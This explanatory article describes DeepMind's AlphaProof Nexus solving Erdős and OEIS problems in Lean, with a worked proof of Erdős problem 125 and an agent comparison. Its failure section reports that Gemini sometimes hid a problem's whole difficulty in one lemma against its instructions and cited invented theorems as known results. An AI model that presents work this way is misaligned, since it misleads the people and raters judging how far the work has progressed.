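Test lemmas can miss an error in the definition of a sequence, because a wrong definition may agree with the right one for the first few terms and differ later. They also test only the sequence, so they cannot catch an error in the translation of the conjecture. For this sequence, the conjecture is a formula that approximates the terms more and more closely as *n* grows, and a calculation with *n* = 3 cannot show whether Gemini translated that formula correctly. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore also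 reviewed the solved conjectures by hand, checking that the translation was right and that nobody had already proved the result.

### What "density" meant in problems 125 and 741(i)

Sometimes the Lean statement is a fair translation and the original wording is ambiguous. This happened with two Erdős problems that mention the "density" of a set, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. To measure it, one takes the share among the numbers up to *N* and lets *N* grow. The share may never settle, however. The numbers with an odd number of digits are an example:

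| Numbers up to | With an odd number of digits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 99 | 9 | 9.1% |
| 999 | 909 | 91.0% |
| 9,999 | 909 | 9.1% |
| 99,999 | 90,909 | 90.9% |

The natural density is the value the share settles on, and this set has none. The lower density is the lowest level the share keeps returning to, here 1/11, and the upper density is the highest, here 10/11. So the set has positive density if that means lower or upper density, but not if it means natural density.

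For problem 125, the agent first found a proof for a statement in which "density" meant natural density. Under that definition, the answer could be no simply because the share of sums has no limit. After the team changed the statement to use lower density, the agent proved that the lower density is zero. This result is stronger because it also rules out a positive natural density, but it leaves open whether the upper density is positive.

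In problem 741(i), the correction reversed the answer. The question is whether every set *A* for which the sums of two members have positive density can be split into two parts that each have the same property. The agent proved that the answer is no for natural density. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, then pointed out that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that the answer is yes for that version.

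The proof helps explain the difference. It cuts the number line into blocks that grow very quickly and assigns the members of *A* in alternate blocks to the two parts, much as the number of digits splits the whole numbers in the example above. Each part dominates in turn, so its sums repeatedly make up a large share of the numbers. That is enough for upper density, but natural density requires the share to settle at one value.

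Bloom's reading of what Erdős meant is a well-informed judgement, but no one can confirm it with Erdős, who died in 1996. Tsoukalas and colleagues treat the first result on 741(i) as a useful diagnostic because it drew attention to the wording.

### Ben Green's problem 57

The team could ask the mathematician Ben Green about problem 57 on his list of 100 open problems. The problem is to determine whether two spaces of functions on an abelian group, each with a certain quadratic structure, are the same. An abelian group is a set with an operation that behaves like addition.

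The agent solved a version in which the functions take real values, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex values. The distinction can matter because real and complex numbers have different properties. For example, the equation *x*² = −1 has no real solutions but two complex ones. A proof for one kind of function therefore may not work for the other.

The agent could not immediately solve the intended version. Approximate numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample on the group of order 3, which works like a clock with three hours. The counterexample included a specific functional, a rule that assigns a number to each function, meant to show that the two spaces differ. Rounding errors can make numerical evidence misleading, so the team wrote a new Lean statement to test whether the candidate disproves the complex-valued conjecture, and the agent proved that it does.

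## Erdős problem 125 from input file to finished proof

Problem 125 is about adding numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1. The set *A* contains the numbers that use only those digits in base 3, and *B* contains the numbers that use only those digits in base 4. A member of *A* is therefore a sum of different powers of 3, and a member of *B* is a sum of different powers of 4:

```
A = 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27, 28, ...
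B = 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, 65, ...
```

*A* + *B* is the set of all sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B*, such as 14 = 10 + 4. If both sets used base 3, every number would be such a sum, because adding two digits that are each 0 or 1 can give any base 3 digit (0, 1 or 2). The next case, with bases 3 and 4, is much harder.

The question is whether *A* + *B* has positive lower density, meaning that the share of numbers below *N* that belong to *A* + *B* stays above some fixed positive percentage as *N* grows.

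### Why the answer looked like yes

Every number up to 61 is in *A* + *B*. The first missing numbers are 62 and 63, because the powers of 3 up to 27 and the powers of 4 up to 16 add up to only 61, and the next power is 64. In *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4*, Hasler and Melfi (2024) list the other missing numbers below 243 as 143, 144 and the 36 numbers from 207 to 242. *A* + *B* therefore contains 203 of the 243 numbers from 0 to 242, or 83.5%.

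*A* and *B* also provide plenty of pairs to add. Below 243, *A* has 32 members and *B* has 16, which makes 512 pairs, or about two for each number. Below 59,049 (3¹⁰), there are more than four pairs for each number. If the sums were spread fairly evenly, they would cover a good share of all numbers. Erdős conjectured in 1996 that the density of the sums was positive.

Hasler and Melfi proved that the number of sums up to *x* is at least of the order of *x* to the power 0.97777. This is close to linear growth but still allows a density of zero, because this power of *x* is about 60% of *x* at ten billion and only 0.6% at 10¹⁰⁰. They also proved that the lower density is at most 1015/1458, or about 0.696.

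### The recorded session

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate their system with a timed record of one session on this problem, in which Gemini could call AlphaProof. The input file used lower density, after the team had replaced an earlier version about natural density. In simplified form, it asks for this:

```lean
def A : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ d ∈ Nat.digits 3 n, d ≤ 1}
def B : Set ℕ := {n | ∀ d ∈ Nat.digits 4 n, d ≤ 1}

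theorem positive_lower_density :
    answer(sorry) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  sorry
```

The first `sorry` is the slot for the answer, and the second is the missing proof. Gemini first worked through the mathematics in words and concluded that the answer was no, so it filled the slot with `False`. This made the theorem a claim that the lower density is not positive. If Gemini had followed Erdős's conjecture and chosen `True`, it would have been trying to prove a false statement.

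Gemini then wrote a proof sketch that left four goals open and sent those goals to AlphaProof. In about ten minutes, AlphaProof proved three of them. It did not settle the fourth, which Gemini judged too large and split into three simpler lemmas. After some more edits, Gemini called AlphaProof again, and this time all six goals had proofs, presumably the three from the first call and the three new lemmas. Finally, Gemini summarized the attempt in ordinary language.

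In this session, Gemini chose the answer, planned the proof and divided the goal that AlphaProof could not prove. AlphaProof wrote the detailed Lean proofs of the pieces. Lean checked those proofs and how they fit together.

The record illustrates a successful session, but many attempts went less well. Even agent D, the version that did best on this problem, failed in about half of its attempts.

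### A similar problem with an easy answer

Having plenty of pairs does not guarantee a positive density. Hasler and Melfi mention an earlier example of Melfi's, the sums of distinct powers of 3, 9 and 81, which have density zero even though there are more than enough combinations to cover all numbers.

Writing the sums in base 81 shows why. The powers of 3 below 81 are 1, 3, 9 and 27, which add up to 40. The powers of 9 below 81 add up to 10, and the only power of 81 below 81 is 1. The total is 51, so the last base-81 digit of a sum can take at most 52 of its 81 possible values. The same limit applies to every other digit, because 81 is a power of all three bases and each list of powers therefore repeats, multiplied by 81. The sums make up at most about 64% of the numbers below 81, 41% of those below 81² and 26% of those below 81³, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

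Apart from 1, no power of 3 equals a power of 4, because powers of 3 are odd and powers of 4 are even. But some are close, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The agent's proof uses these near matches.

### Splitting a sum into top and bottom digits

Take a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are close together, written 3^*k* and 4^*m*. The proof cuts each member of *A* before its last *k* digits, and each member of *B* before its last *m* digits:

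```
a = 3^k · a_top + a_bot        a_bot ≤ (3^k − 1)/2
b = 4^m · b_top + b_bot        b_bot ≤ (4^m − 1)/3
```

The limits on the right hold because the bottom digits are at most 1. With *k* = 5, the largest bottom part in base 3 is 11111, which is 121. With *m* = 4, the largest bottom part in base 4 is 1111, which is 85. The top parts also use only the digits 0 and 1, so `a_top` is in *A* and `b_top` is in *B*.

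A fact like the first limit could become a goal in Lean:

```lean
lemma bottom_le (k a : ℕ) (ha : a ∈ A) :
    2 * (a % 3 ^ k) + 1 ≤ 3 ^ k := by
  sorry
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, which here is the number formed by the last *k* digits. This example lemma isn't from the agent's file, but a sketch can leave routine steps like it to AlphaProof.

Suppose that 3^*k* is the smaller of the two powers. The sum *x* = *a* + *b* can then be rearranged as a multiple of 3^*k* plus a remainder:

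```
x = 3^k · y + c

y = a_top + b_top
c = (4^m − 3^k) · b_top + a_bot + b_bot
```

For example, 325 is 110001 in base 3, and 272 is 10100 in base 4. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 4, both top parts are 1, and the bottom parts are 82 and 16. The sum, 597, is 243 · 2 + 111. The remainder, 111, is the sum of the bottom parts plus 13, the difference between 256 and 243.

*y* is also a sum of a member of *A* and a member of *B*, so every large member of *A* + *B* comes from a smaller one, *y*, and a remainder, *c*. If *y* has few possible values and *c* has too few to offset that, large members must be scarce too.

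### How much the share falls

To turn this into a bound, let *M* be the smaller of the two powers and let *N*₀ be any starting point. If *x* is below *M* · *N*₀, then *y* and `b_top` are both below *N*₀, so the remainder is at most

```
C = |4^m − 3^k| · N0 + (3^k − 1)/2 + (4^m − 1)/3
```

and can take at most *C* + 1 values. The number of sums below *M* · *N*₀ is therefore at most the number of sums below *N*₀ multiplied by *C* + 1. Dividing by *M* · *N*₀ turns these counts into shares:

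```
share below M · N0  ≤  (share below N0) · (C + 1)/M
```

The smallest useful example has *k* = 5, *m* = 4 and *N*₀ = 1. The only number below 1 is 0, which is in *A* + *B*, so the starting share is 100%. *C* is 13 + 121 + 85 = 219, so by the formula the share below 243 is at most 220/243, or about 0.905. The true share is 203/243. The bound is higher because it includes the mismatch of 13, which cannot occur here since `b_top` is 0, and ignores the four gaps at 62, 63, 143 and 144.

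When the two powers are almost equal, the bottom part of *a* is at most about half of *M* and the bottom part of *b* at most about a third. Together they reach at most five-sixths of *M*, and this is why the share falls. The mismatch works against this, because it is multiplied by *N*₀. A difference that hardly matters for a small starting point can make the bound useless for a larger one:

| Powers | Difference | Factor for *N*₀ = 1 | Factor for *N*₀ = 243 |
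|---|---|---|---|
| 3⁵ and 4⁴ | 5.3% | 0.905 | 13.9 |
| 3⁵³ and 4⁴² | 0.21% | 0.836 | 1.34 |
| 3⁶⁶⁵ and 4⁵²⁷ | 0.0044% | 0.833 | 0.844 |

A factor above 1 is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%. The agent's proof requires a factor of at most 0.99 each time. With *N*₀ = 243, this requires a power of 3 and a power of 4 that agree to within about 0.06%. The first such pair above 1 is 3⁶⁶⁵ and 4⁵²⁷, which both have 318 digits.

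### Why close enough powers always exist

The proof has to work for every starting point, so it needs powers of 3 and 4 that are as close as one likes. Such powers exist if ln 4/ln 3, which is about 1.26186, is irrational. It is irrational because if it were a fraction *k*/*m*, then 4^*m* would equal 3^*k*, but 4^*m* is even and 3^*k* is odd.

By Dirichlet's approximation theorem, any irrational number has infinitely many fractions *k*/*m* that differ from it by less than 1/*m*². For ln 4/ln 3, multiplying that difference by *m* · ln 3 shows that *m* · ln 4 and *k* · ln 3 differ by less than ln 3/*m*, or about 1.1/*m*. As *m* grows, this difference shrinks to zero, so the ratio of 4^*m* to 3^*k* approaches 1. However large *N*₀ is, some pair is close enough to give a factor of 0.99 or less.

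### Repeating the step

The proof now repeats this step. Starting from some *N*₀, it uses a suitable pair of powers to reach a larger number *N*₁ = *M* · *N*₀, where the share is at most 0.99 times its value at *N*₀. It then starts from *N*₁ and uses a much closer pair to reach *N*₂, and so on. After *r* rounds the share is at most 0.99^*r*, which is about 37% for 100 rounds and less than 1% for 500. This bound eventually falls below any positive percentage, so the lower density is zero.

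The first round starts from 243 and ends at a number with 320 digits, where the share is at most about 70.5%. The second round needs two powers that differ by less than one part in 10³²⁰. A computer could never count sums up to numbers of this size, and the counts that are feasible might well make a positive density look plausible.

Hasler and Melfi had already used powers of 3 and 4 that nearly match. Their bound of 1015/1458 is 5/6 times 203/243. One round of the agent's argument, starting from 243, gives the same value in the limit as the match becomes perfect. A second round would have lowered the bound to about 0.58, and further rounds would have taken it to zero. Their paper was mainly about showing that the set is large, and the bound was a by-product, which may be why they didn't pursue it.

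The new idea in the agent's proof was to repeat the step with closer and closer powers. The argument is short and uses only standard tools, but it settled a question that had been open since 1996. The May preprint doesn't cite Hasler and Melfi's paper, and the proof doesn't show whether Gemini had seen their method during training.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof limits the share only at the special numbers *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on, and the share may rise again between them. The share already swings among small numbers. Of the numbers from 0 to 206, 98% are in *A* + *B*, but none of the next 36 are, so the share falls to 83.5% by 242.

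The argument therefore doesn't determine the upper density. When the team posted the result on the Erdős Problems website, participants in the discussion there noted that either the upper density is also zero, so *A* + *B* has natural density zero, or it is positive, so *A* + *B* has no natural density. As of May 2026, nobody had determined which is true.

The result also answers part of a broader question from Hasler and Melfi, who asked whether sums of distinct powers always have positive density when the bases have no common factors and there are enough combinations to cover all numbers. Bases 3 and 4 meet both conditions, so the agent's proof shows that the answer is no.

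## The 2026 run on open problems: results and failures

Tsoukalas and colleagues gave agent D, the full-featured version of AlphaProof Nexus, 353 open Erdős problems, including Problem 125. The agent settled nine (2.5%). In a second run, it proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the OEIS, the catalogue of integer sequences. Both percentages depend heavily on how the problems reached the agent.

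### Where the problems came from

Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website lists more than 1,200 of them, and contributors have translated some of these into Lean for Formal Conjectures, the collection the team used. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, calls it "an open and evolving benchmark". *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the collection also has numbered versions and frozen subsets. These let different teams test their systems on the same wording even though the statements change over time.

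The team ran agent D on every Erdős statement in the collection as of early February 2026, so it could not improve the success rate by leaving out hard problems. But the team acknowledges that the 353 statements are not a representative sample of Erdős's questions. Contributors are more likely to translate a question about whole numbers, which may take only a few lines of Lean, than one about objects missing from Mathlib, which needs definitions first.

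Agent D could run up to 3,000 episodes on each problem. At 90 edits per episode, that allows up to 270,000 edits, so many of the failures probably came after a long search.

The OEIS problems went through much more selection. The team started with 2,649 open conjectures and had Gemini choose 500 that were interesting, not trivial, not famous and well suited to automated proof. Eight were lost to a Lean upgrade, leaving 492. Selecting for suitability to automated proof may explain part of the higher success rate.

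### The nine Erdős results

The nine results cover seven numbered problems, because problems 12 and 741 account for two results each. The questions in problem 12 date from 1970, problem 846 from 1992, problem 26 from 1995 and problem 125 from 1996.

| Problem | Question | Answer and main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | Suppose no member of an infinite set divides the sum of two larger members. Can the set have at least a fixed multiple of √*N* members up to every large *N*? | Yes. Put the members in widely spaced blocks and control their remainders |
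| 12(ii) | Is there a fixed *c* > 0 such that every set of this kind has fewer than *N*^(1−*c*) members up to *N*, for infinitely many *N*? | No. Use the same method with denser blocks |
| 26 (variant) | If the reciprocals of a sequence add up to infinity, can adding some fixed number to every term make nearly all numbers multiples of a term? | No. Make all later terms share a prime factor, whatever number one adds |
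| 125 (variant) | Do the sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4 have positive lower density? | No. Cut the numbers repeatedly at nearly equal powers |
| 138 (variant) | Do the differences between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit? | Yes. Extend a colouring one number at a time |
| 152 | If all sums of two members of a set are different, must the number of sums with no neighbouring sum grow with the set? | Yes. Count the pairs of sums that are 1, 2 or 3 apart |
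| 741(i) | If the sums of two members of a set have positive upper density, can one split the set into two parts with the same property? | Yes. Assign alternate blocks to the two parts |
| 741(ii) | Can every number be a sum of two members of a set, even though any split into two parts leaves one part whose sums have arbitrarily long gaps? | Yes. Remove long stretches of numbers but leave one number in each |
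| 846 | If any *n* points of an infinite set include a fixed share with no three on a line, is the set a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line? | No. Turn triangles in a network into points on a line |

For problems 12, 26, 125 and 138, the agent answered only part of the problem or a variant of it. A third question in problem 12, whether the reciprocals of the set's members can have an infinite sum, is still open and looks difficult.

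The agent settled a variant of problem 26 that Erdős did not pose. Erdős had asked whether one can always add a fixed number to every term of a sequence so that almost every whole number is a multiple of some new term, and Ruzsa found a simple counterexample. In the variant, the share of whole numbers that are such multiples only has to reach any chosen target below 100%, and the added number can depend on the target. A counterexample must therefore keep that share below some fixed level under 100%, whatever number is added.

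The agent constructed a sequence that does this. For any number *k* added to every term, all the terms from some point on become multiples of a single prime that is at least 29, so their multiples make up at most 1/29 of all numbers. The multiples of the earlier terms make up at most 30%, so the total is at most about 33.4%. The proof only required a total below 75%.

Problem 12 had attracted more attention, and several mathematicians had published partial results on it. The agent's set consists of blocks, each with its own odd prime. Every member of a block is a multiple of its prime, and every member of a later block leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by that prime. Suppose *a* belongs to the block for 7, and *b* and *c* are larger members of the set, at least one of them from a later block. Then *b* + *c* leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 7. Since *a* is a multiple of 7, it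 cannot divide *b* + *c*.

If *a*, *b* and *c* are all in the same block, they are so close together that *b* + *c* is less than 3*a*. The only multiple of *a* that the sum could equal is 2*a*, which would make *a* the average of *b* and *c*. The published proof rules this out with an elaborate choice of members that avoids such averages. This choice is unnecessary because *b* and *c* are both larger than *a*, so their sum must be more than 2*a*. Lean's check that a proof is valid does not detect unnecessary parts.

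After the team posted the proofs, someone pointed out that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both questions. The answer to part (ii) also settles part (i), because a set with about *N*^0.9 members up to *N* has more than √*N*. The agent proved the two separately because Formal Conjectures lists them as separate theorems.

### Problem 138: colouring one number at a time

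Suppose someone colours each of the numbers from 1 to *N* red or blue. If *N* is large enough, there must be *k* evenly spaced numbers of the same colour, such as 2, 5 and 8 for *k* = 3. The van der Waerden number *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* for which this is unavoidable. *W*(3) is 9, because the following colouring of 1 to 8 avoids three evenly spaced numbers of one colour, and no colouring of 1 to 9 does:

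```
1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
R R B B R R B B
```

The question is whether *W*(*k* + 1) − *W*(*k*) grows without limit. The agent proved that it does by showing that the difference is always at least *k*.

The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers below *W*(*k*) that avoids *k* evenly spaced numbers of one colour. It then adds *k* more numbers, one at a time. Each new number becomes red unless that would complete *k* + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case it becomes blue. In the example, 9, 10 and 11 can all be red:

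```
1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 11
R R B B R R B B R R  R
```

No four evenly spaced numbers have the same colour, so *W*(4) is at least 12, which is *W*(3) + 3.

The procedure would get stuck only if some number could be neither red nor blue. Suppose 11 cannot be red because 8, 9 and 10 are red, and cannot be blue because 5, 7 and 9 are blue. Then 9 would be both red and blue, which is a contradiction.

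The same thing happens in general. Suppose the red numbers that block the new number are spaced *r* apart and the blue ones *b* apart. The original colouring had no *k* evenly spaced numbers of one colour, so each blocking sequence must contain a newly added number. This means *r* and *b* are at most *k* − 1. Going back *b* steps along the red sequence and going back *r* steps along the blue sequence both lead to the number *r* × *b* below the blocked one, which would again have to be both red and blue.

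The true value of *W*(4) is 35, so the bound of 12 is weak but enough to answer the question. Bloom noted on the Erdős Problems website that the argument also works when the forbidden sequences have different lengths for red and blue. A proof this short may mean that few people had seriously tried the problem, although short arguments can be hard to find.

### Problem 846: turning triangles into lines

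Problem 846 is about points in the plane, but the agent's proof starts with a network in which every two vertices share an edge. It labels the vertices with numbers and turns the edge between *a* and *b* into a point:

```
edge between a and b   →   point (a + b, a² + ab + b²)
```

With this formula, the three edges of a triangle always give three points on a line. For vertices 1, 2 and 4, the points are:

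```
1 and 2   →   (3, 7)
1 and 4   →   (5, 21)
2 and 4   →   (6, 28)
```

The height rises by 14 over a distance of 2 from the first point to the second, and by 7 over a distance of 1 from the second to the third. Both slopes are 7, which is the sum of the three labels.

Three edges that do not form a triangle must not give points on the same line. With the labels 1 to 6, the edges 1–6, 2–5 and 3–4 would all give points with first coordinate 7, which lie on a vertical line. The agent avoids this by using labels that grow extremely fast, so that the largest label in any calculation outweighs the rest. Three points then lie on a line exactly when their edges form a triangle.

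This lets the proof use two known facts about networks. The vertices of any network with *n* edges can be divided into two groups so that at least *n*/2 of the edges run between the groups, and those edges form no triangle. So any *n* of the points include at least *n*/2 with no three on a line, as the problem requires.

The other fact comes from Ramsey theory, which studies unavoidable patterns. Any colouring of the edges of this infinite network with finitely many colours contains a triangle whose edges are all the same colour. Dividing the points into finitely many sets amounts to colouring the edges, so one of those sets must contain three points on a line. The whole set therefore cannot be a union of finitely many sets that each have no three points on a line.

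The proof is elegant, but the result, though listed as an open problem, was not entirely new. An internal OpenAI model had found it independently, and participants on the Erdős Problems website pointed out that it follows from earlier work by Reiher, Rödl and Sales.

### How much the success rate says

In comments he and colleagues gave on the paper, Johannes Schmitt said that some of the results were real progress on small questions that people had tried and failed to answer. He said others were partial, or close to existing literature that nobody had recognised as a way to solve the problem. Schmitt was describing the mathematical community's reaction as he saw it, and said he was not an expert in these fields.

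The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares the success rate of 9 out of 353, about 2.5%, with mathematician Terence Tao's estimate that AI succeeds on 1% to 2% of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. The rate is slightly above that range, but the comparison is rough because people count successes differently.

Researchers studying Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that works in natural language, started with 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open and reported 13 positive outcomes. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating this as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that were already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says Aletheia solved four on its own.

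The label "open" is also unreliable. Erdős problem 397, for example, is the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Each of the nine AlphaProof Nexus results has a complete Lean proof, so the count does not mix proofs with results found by searching the literature. But Lean cannot determine whether someone had already proved a theorem, or whether people had missed an easy proof from known results.

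### The integer sequences

One of the 44 OEIS results is the conjectured formula for the sequence in the test-lemma example, which counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, …, *n*} with a whole-number average. The conjecture was that this count is very close to

```
2^(n+1)/n · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵)
```

when *n* is large, with an error much smaller than the last term. For *n* = 10 the formula gives about 236.7, and the true number is 238.

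About one in every *k* subsets of size *k* has a whole-number average. Adding up these estimates for all sizes gives a total that the formula approximates. The agent had to prove that the estimates are accurate enough, and it showed that their errors total at most 2*n* · 2^(*n*/2). For *n* = 100, that bound is less than one part in ten billion of the total.

Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that finding the formula was a good part of the work. The agent replaced an expert's well-supported guess with a proof, sparing people some tedious calculation. The researchers also say that this conjecture, and another whose proof they wrote out in prose, had probably received little attention. So the 44 results are better evidence that the agent can settle neglected, technical questions than that it can solve problems many people have worked on.

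### How attempts failed

The agent left 344 Erdős problems and 448 OEIS conjectures unsolved. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe two patterns in the failures. Sometimes Gemini put the entire difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. At other times it presented a statement as a known theorem from the literature when no such theorem existed.

An invented example based on problem 138 shows what both could look like. Suppose `W` is the van der Waerden number and a sketch contains this lemma:

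```lean
-- This is a standard result.
lemma growth (k : ℕ) : W k + k ≤ W (k + 1) := by
  sorry
```

With this lemma, a few routine lines prove that the differences grow without limit. The sketch compiles and looks almost finished because it has only one gap, but the missing proof is the whole colouring argument. The comment adds to this false impression by suggesting that someone else has already supplied the proof.

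Forbidding this by instruction is hard because the lemma is a sensible goal, and the agent's real proof uses the same inequality. The sketch fails only if nobody proves the lemma, and Lean doesn't limit how hard a single lemma can be. Agent D's raters are supposed to penalise such gaps, but they can do so only when they detect them.

Neither pattern can produce a false result that passes the final check. Lean records every `sorry` that a theorem depends on, so SafeVerify rejects the proof even if the missing lemma looks reasonable. If Gemini cites an invented theorem by name, Lean returns an error because the name is undefined. If Gemini states the theorem itself, it has to prove it, leave a `sorry` or declare a new axiom, and SafeVerify rejects proofs that depend on `sorry` or a forbidden axiom.

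When a prose proof says "by a well-known theorem", the reader has to find the theorem and check that its conditions apply. A language model can write a convincing reference to a theorem that nobody has proved, and an expert may spend hours looking for it.

Lean also rejects a proof that relies on a real theorem nobody has translated into Lean, because this leaves the same gap as an invented theorem. A mathematician could cite the real theorem, but the agent has to prove it from what Mathlib contains. Some failures may therefore come from theorems missing from Mathlib rather than from the difficulty of the open problem.

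The final check also doesn't save the computing time spent on such a sketch. When the budget runs out, the failure doesn't show whether the problem was too hard, the library lacked the necessary results, or the Lean statement was wrong. A mathematician can learn more by reading the remaining gaps in the proof.

### Use in current research

Gergely Bérczi, of Aarhus University, was the first research mathematician to use AlphaProof Nexus. The university reports that he identified suitable problems, validated the solutions and helped write the prose versions of the proofs. His experience shows that people still did much of the work around the Lean proofs, though he is a co-author of the paper, so his account is not independent. He has also tested AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system that works in natural language. The university describes it as complementary to AlphaProof Nexus.

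The mathematicians who worked with the team said that even failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem. Because Lean had checked the rest of each sketch, they could concentrate on the unresolved goals. The team doesn't say how often this helped.

In algebraic geometry, the team tried eight problems, from textbook-style exercises to open questions. The agent solved two of the four open ones. One of them, which had been open for about 15 years, concerns counting monomials, which are products of variables such as *x*²*y*. An example starts with *x*²*y* and *z*³, both of degree 3, and counts the monomials that divide at least one of them:

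| Degree | Monomials | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | *x*, *y*, *z* | 3 |
| 2 | *x*², *xy*, *z*² | 3 |
| 3 | *x*²*y*, *z*³ | 2 |

The counts 1, 3, 3, 2 form a log-concave sequence, meaning that the square of each number except the first and last is at least the product of its two neighbours. Here, 3² is at least 1 × 3 and also at least 3 × 2. Such counts are Hilbert functions, which record the size of an algebraic object degree by degree. Many families of Hilbert functions are not log-concave, but the agent proved that these counts always are when there are three variables and two starting monomials of equal degree. This was the main case that was still open. The proof splits the count into two simpler ones and works through the ways they can combine.

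In optimization, the agent worked on anchored gradient descent-ascent, a method for problems in which one variable is chosen to minimize a quantity and another to maximize it. At each step, ordinary gradient descent-ascent moves each variable a little in the direction that helps. This can fail even for *x* · *y*, where the solution is *x* = *y* = 0. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the method moves to (1, 0.5) and then to (0.75, 1), farther from the solution each time.

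The anchored method also pulls the variables back towards the starting point, with a force that weakens over time. How fast it converges depends on the schedule for the steps and the pull. The team had the agent search for a schedule and a convergence proof together, since a schedule that looks fast has little use if nobody can prove it works. A proof attempt that narrowly fails may also show how to adjust the schedule. The agent proved a better convergence rate than earlier work had established, for a modified version of the method. The rate applies to the last point the method reaches, not only to an average of all its points.

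The agent also resolved several conjectures about quantum optics, in a project with the physicist Mario Krenn. In graph theory, it proved a lower bound on how many endpoints a tree can have if it connects all the points of a network. Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures, had proposed that bound in 1996.

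## Which parts mattered: the comparison of four agents

Agent A, the simplest version of AlphaProof Nexus, can also solve all nine Erdős problems that the full-featured agent D solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues found this in a test after the main search and call the result surprising. Agent A lacks AlphaProof and the shared database of proof sketches, so the result raises the question of how much those two additions contributed.

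When the team planned the search, agent D did well on competition benchmarks and simpler loops did not. Working through hundreds of open problems was expensive, so the team used only agent D, which looked strongest. Opinions about simple loops were already changing. In February 2026, when the team collected its Erdős problems, Requena and colleagues reported that repeated repair with compiler feedback was enough to outperform many provers that were more complex.

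### Turning 100 runs into ten attempts

The team tested all four agents on the nine problems. Agents C and D, whose subagents share a database, made ten attempts at each problem, with ten prover subagents per attempt. The subagents in agents A and B don't share information, so the team could run 100 of them separately and group the results afterwards. Each group of ten runs counts as one attempt with ten parallel subagents and succeeds if at least one run finds a proof. The solve rate is the share of groups that succeed. The team also regrouped the same runs to simulate attempts with one, three or six subagents.

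The cost of a successful group is the total cost of its runs up to the first proof, because a real system would stop at that point. Suppose ten runs start together and each costs $5 an hour. One finds a proof after 6 hours and another after 11. The group counts as one success that cost 10 × 6 × $5 = $300, whereas ten separate attempts would count as two successes, costing $30 and $55, and eight failures. In this example, grouping raises the solve rate from 20% to 100% and the average cost of a success from $42.50 to $300.

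The team compared costs in dollars because the agents use computing power in different ways. Agent D's cost, for example, also includes its raters. The figures use Google's standard prices for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, so they are somewhat too low if many prompts were longer. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours.

### What each addition did to the solve rate

With ten subagents per attempt, the solve rates were:

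| Problem | A: basic | B: with AlphaProof | C: with shared database | D: with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
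| Successes in total | 79 of 90 | 80 of 90 | 62 of 90 | 72 of 90 |

Each percentage comes from ten attempts or groups, so 10% means a single success.

All four agents solved five of the problems at least 90% of the time, and most of the differences come from the other four problems. Agent D did best on problem 125. Agent A solved that problem in only one group, which probably means that one run out of 100 found a proof. Agent A did better than agent D on problem 152, succeeding in eight groups out of ten compared with agent D's one.

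With so few attempts, some of these gaps could be luck. On problem 125, agents A and D had six successes between them. If these had fallen at random among the 20 groups and attempts, agent A would have had at most one about 7% of the time. On problem 152 they had nine successes together, and by the same calculation agent D would have had at most one only about 0.3% of the time. So the evidence that agent A is better on problem 152 is stronger than the evidence that agent D is better on problem 125.

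Agent D did worse than the other three agents on problem 152, which is the second hardest of the nine by the four agents' average solve rate. This complicates the team's conclusion that agent D keeps an advantage on the hardest problems. That advantage seems to depend on the particular problem as well as on how hard it is.

Agent C never had a higher solve rate than agent A, and its rate was lower on seven of the nine problems. The shared database and the raters therefore didn't help on their own, and they may have lowered the solve rate. AlphaProof on its own also made little difference, since agents A and B differ only on problem 125, by one group.

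The two additions did better together. Adding AlphaProof to the shared database raised the number of successes from none to five on problem 125, and from five to ten on problem 138. One possible reason is that the raters in agent C have to judge an unproved lemma just by reading it. In agent D they can also see whether AlphaProof proved or disproved it, and every subagent can reuse the stored result. The team didn't test this explanation, and the results on problem 152 don't support it, because successes there fell from three to one after the same change.

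### Cost and time

On problems 125 and 138, agent D's successes cost between a fifth and a half as much as those of agents A and B. On the remaining problems, agent D was about half as cost-efficient. Agents A and D had very different costs on problem 138, even though both solved it every time.

Agents A and B performed about equally well on four of the six problems in the main comparison, and agent B was more efficient on 12(ii) and 125. The difference on 125 is very weak evidence, because agent A succeeded once and agent B twice. The time the agents needed followed roughly the same pattern as the cost. Agent B was faster than agent A on several problems, and agent D was much faster than both on 125 and 138.

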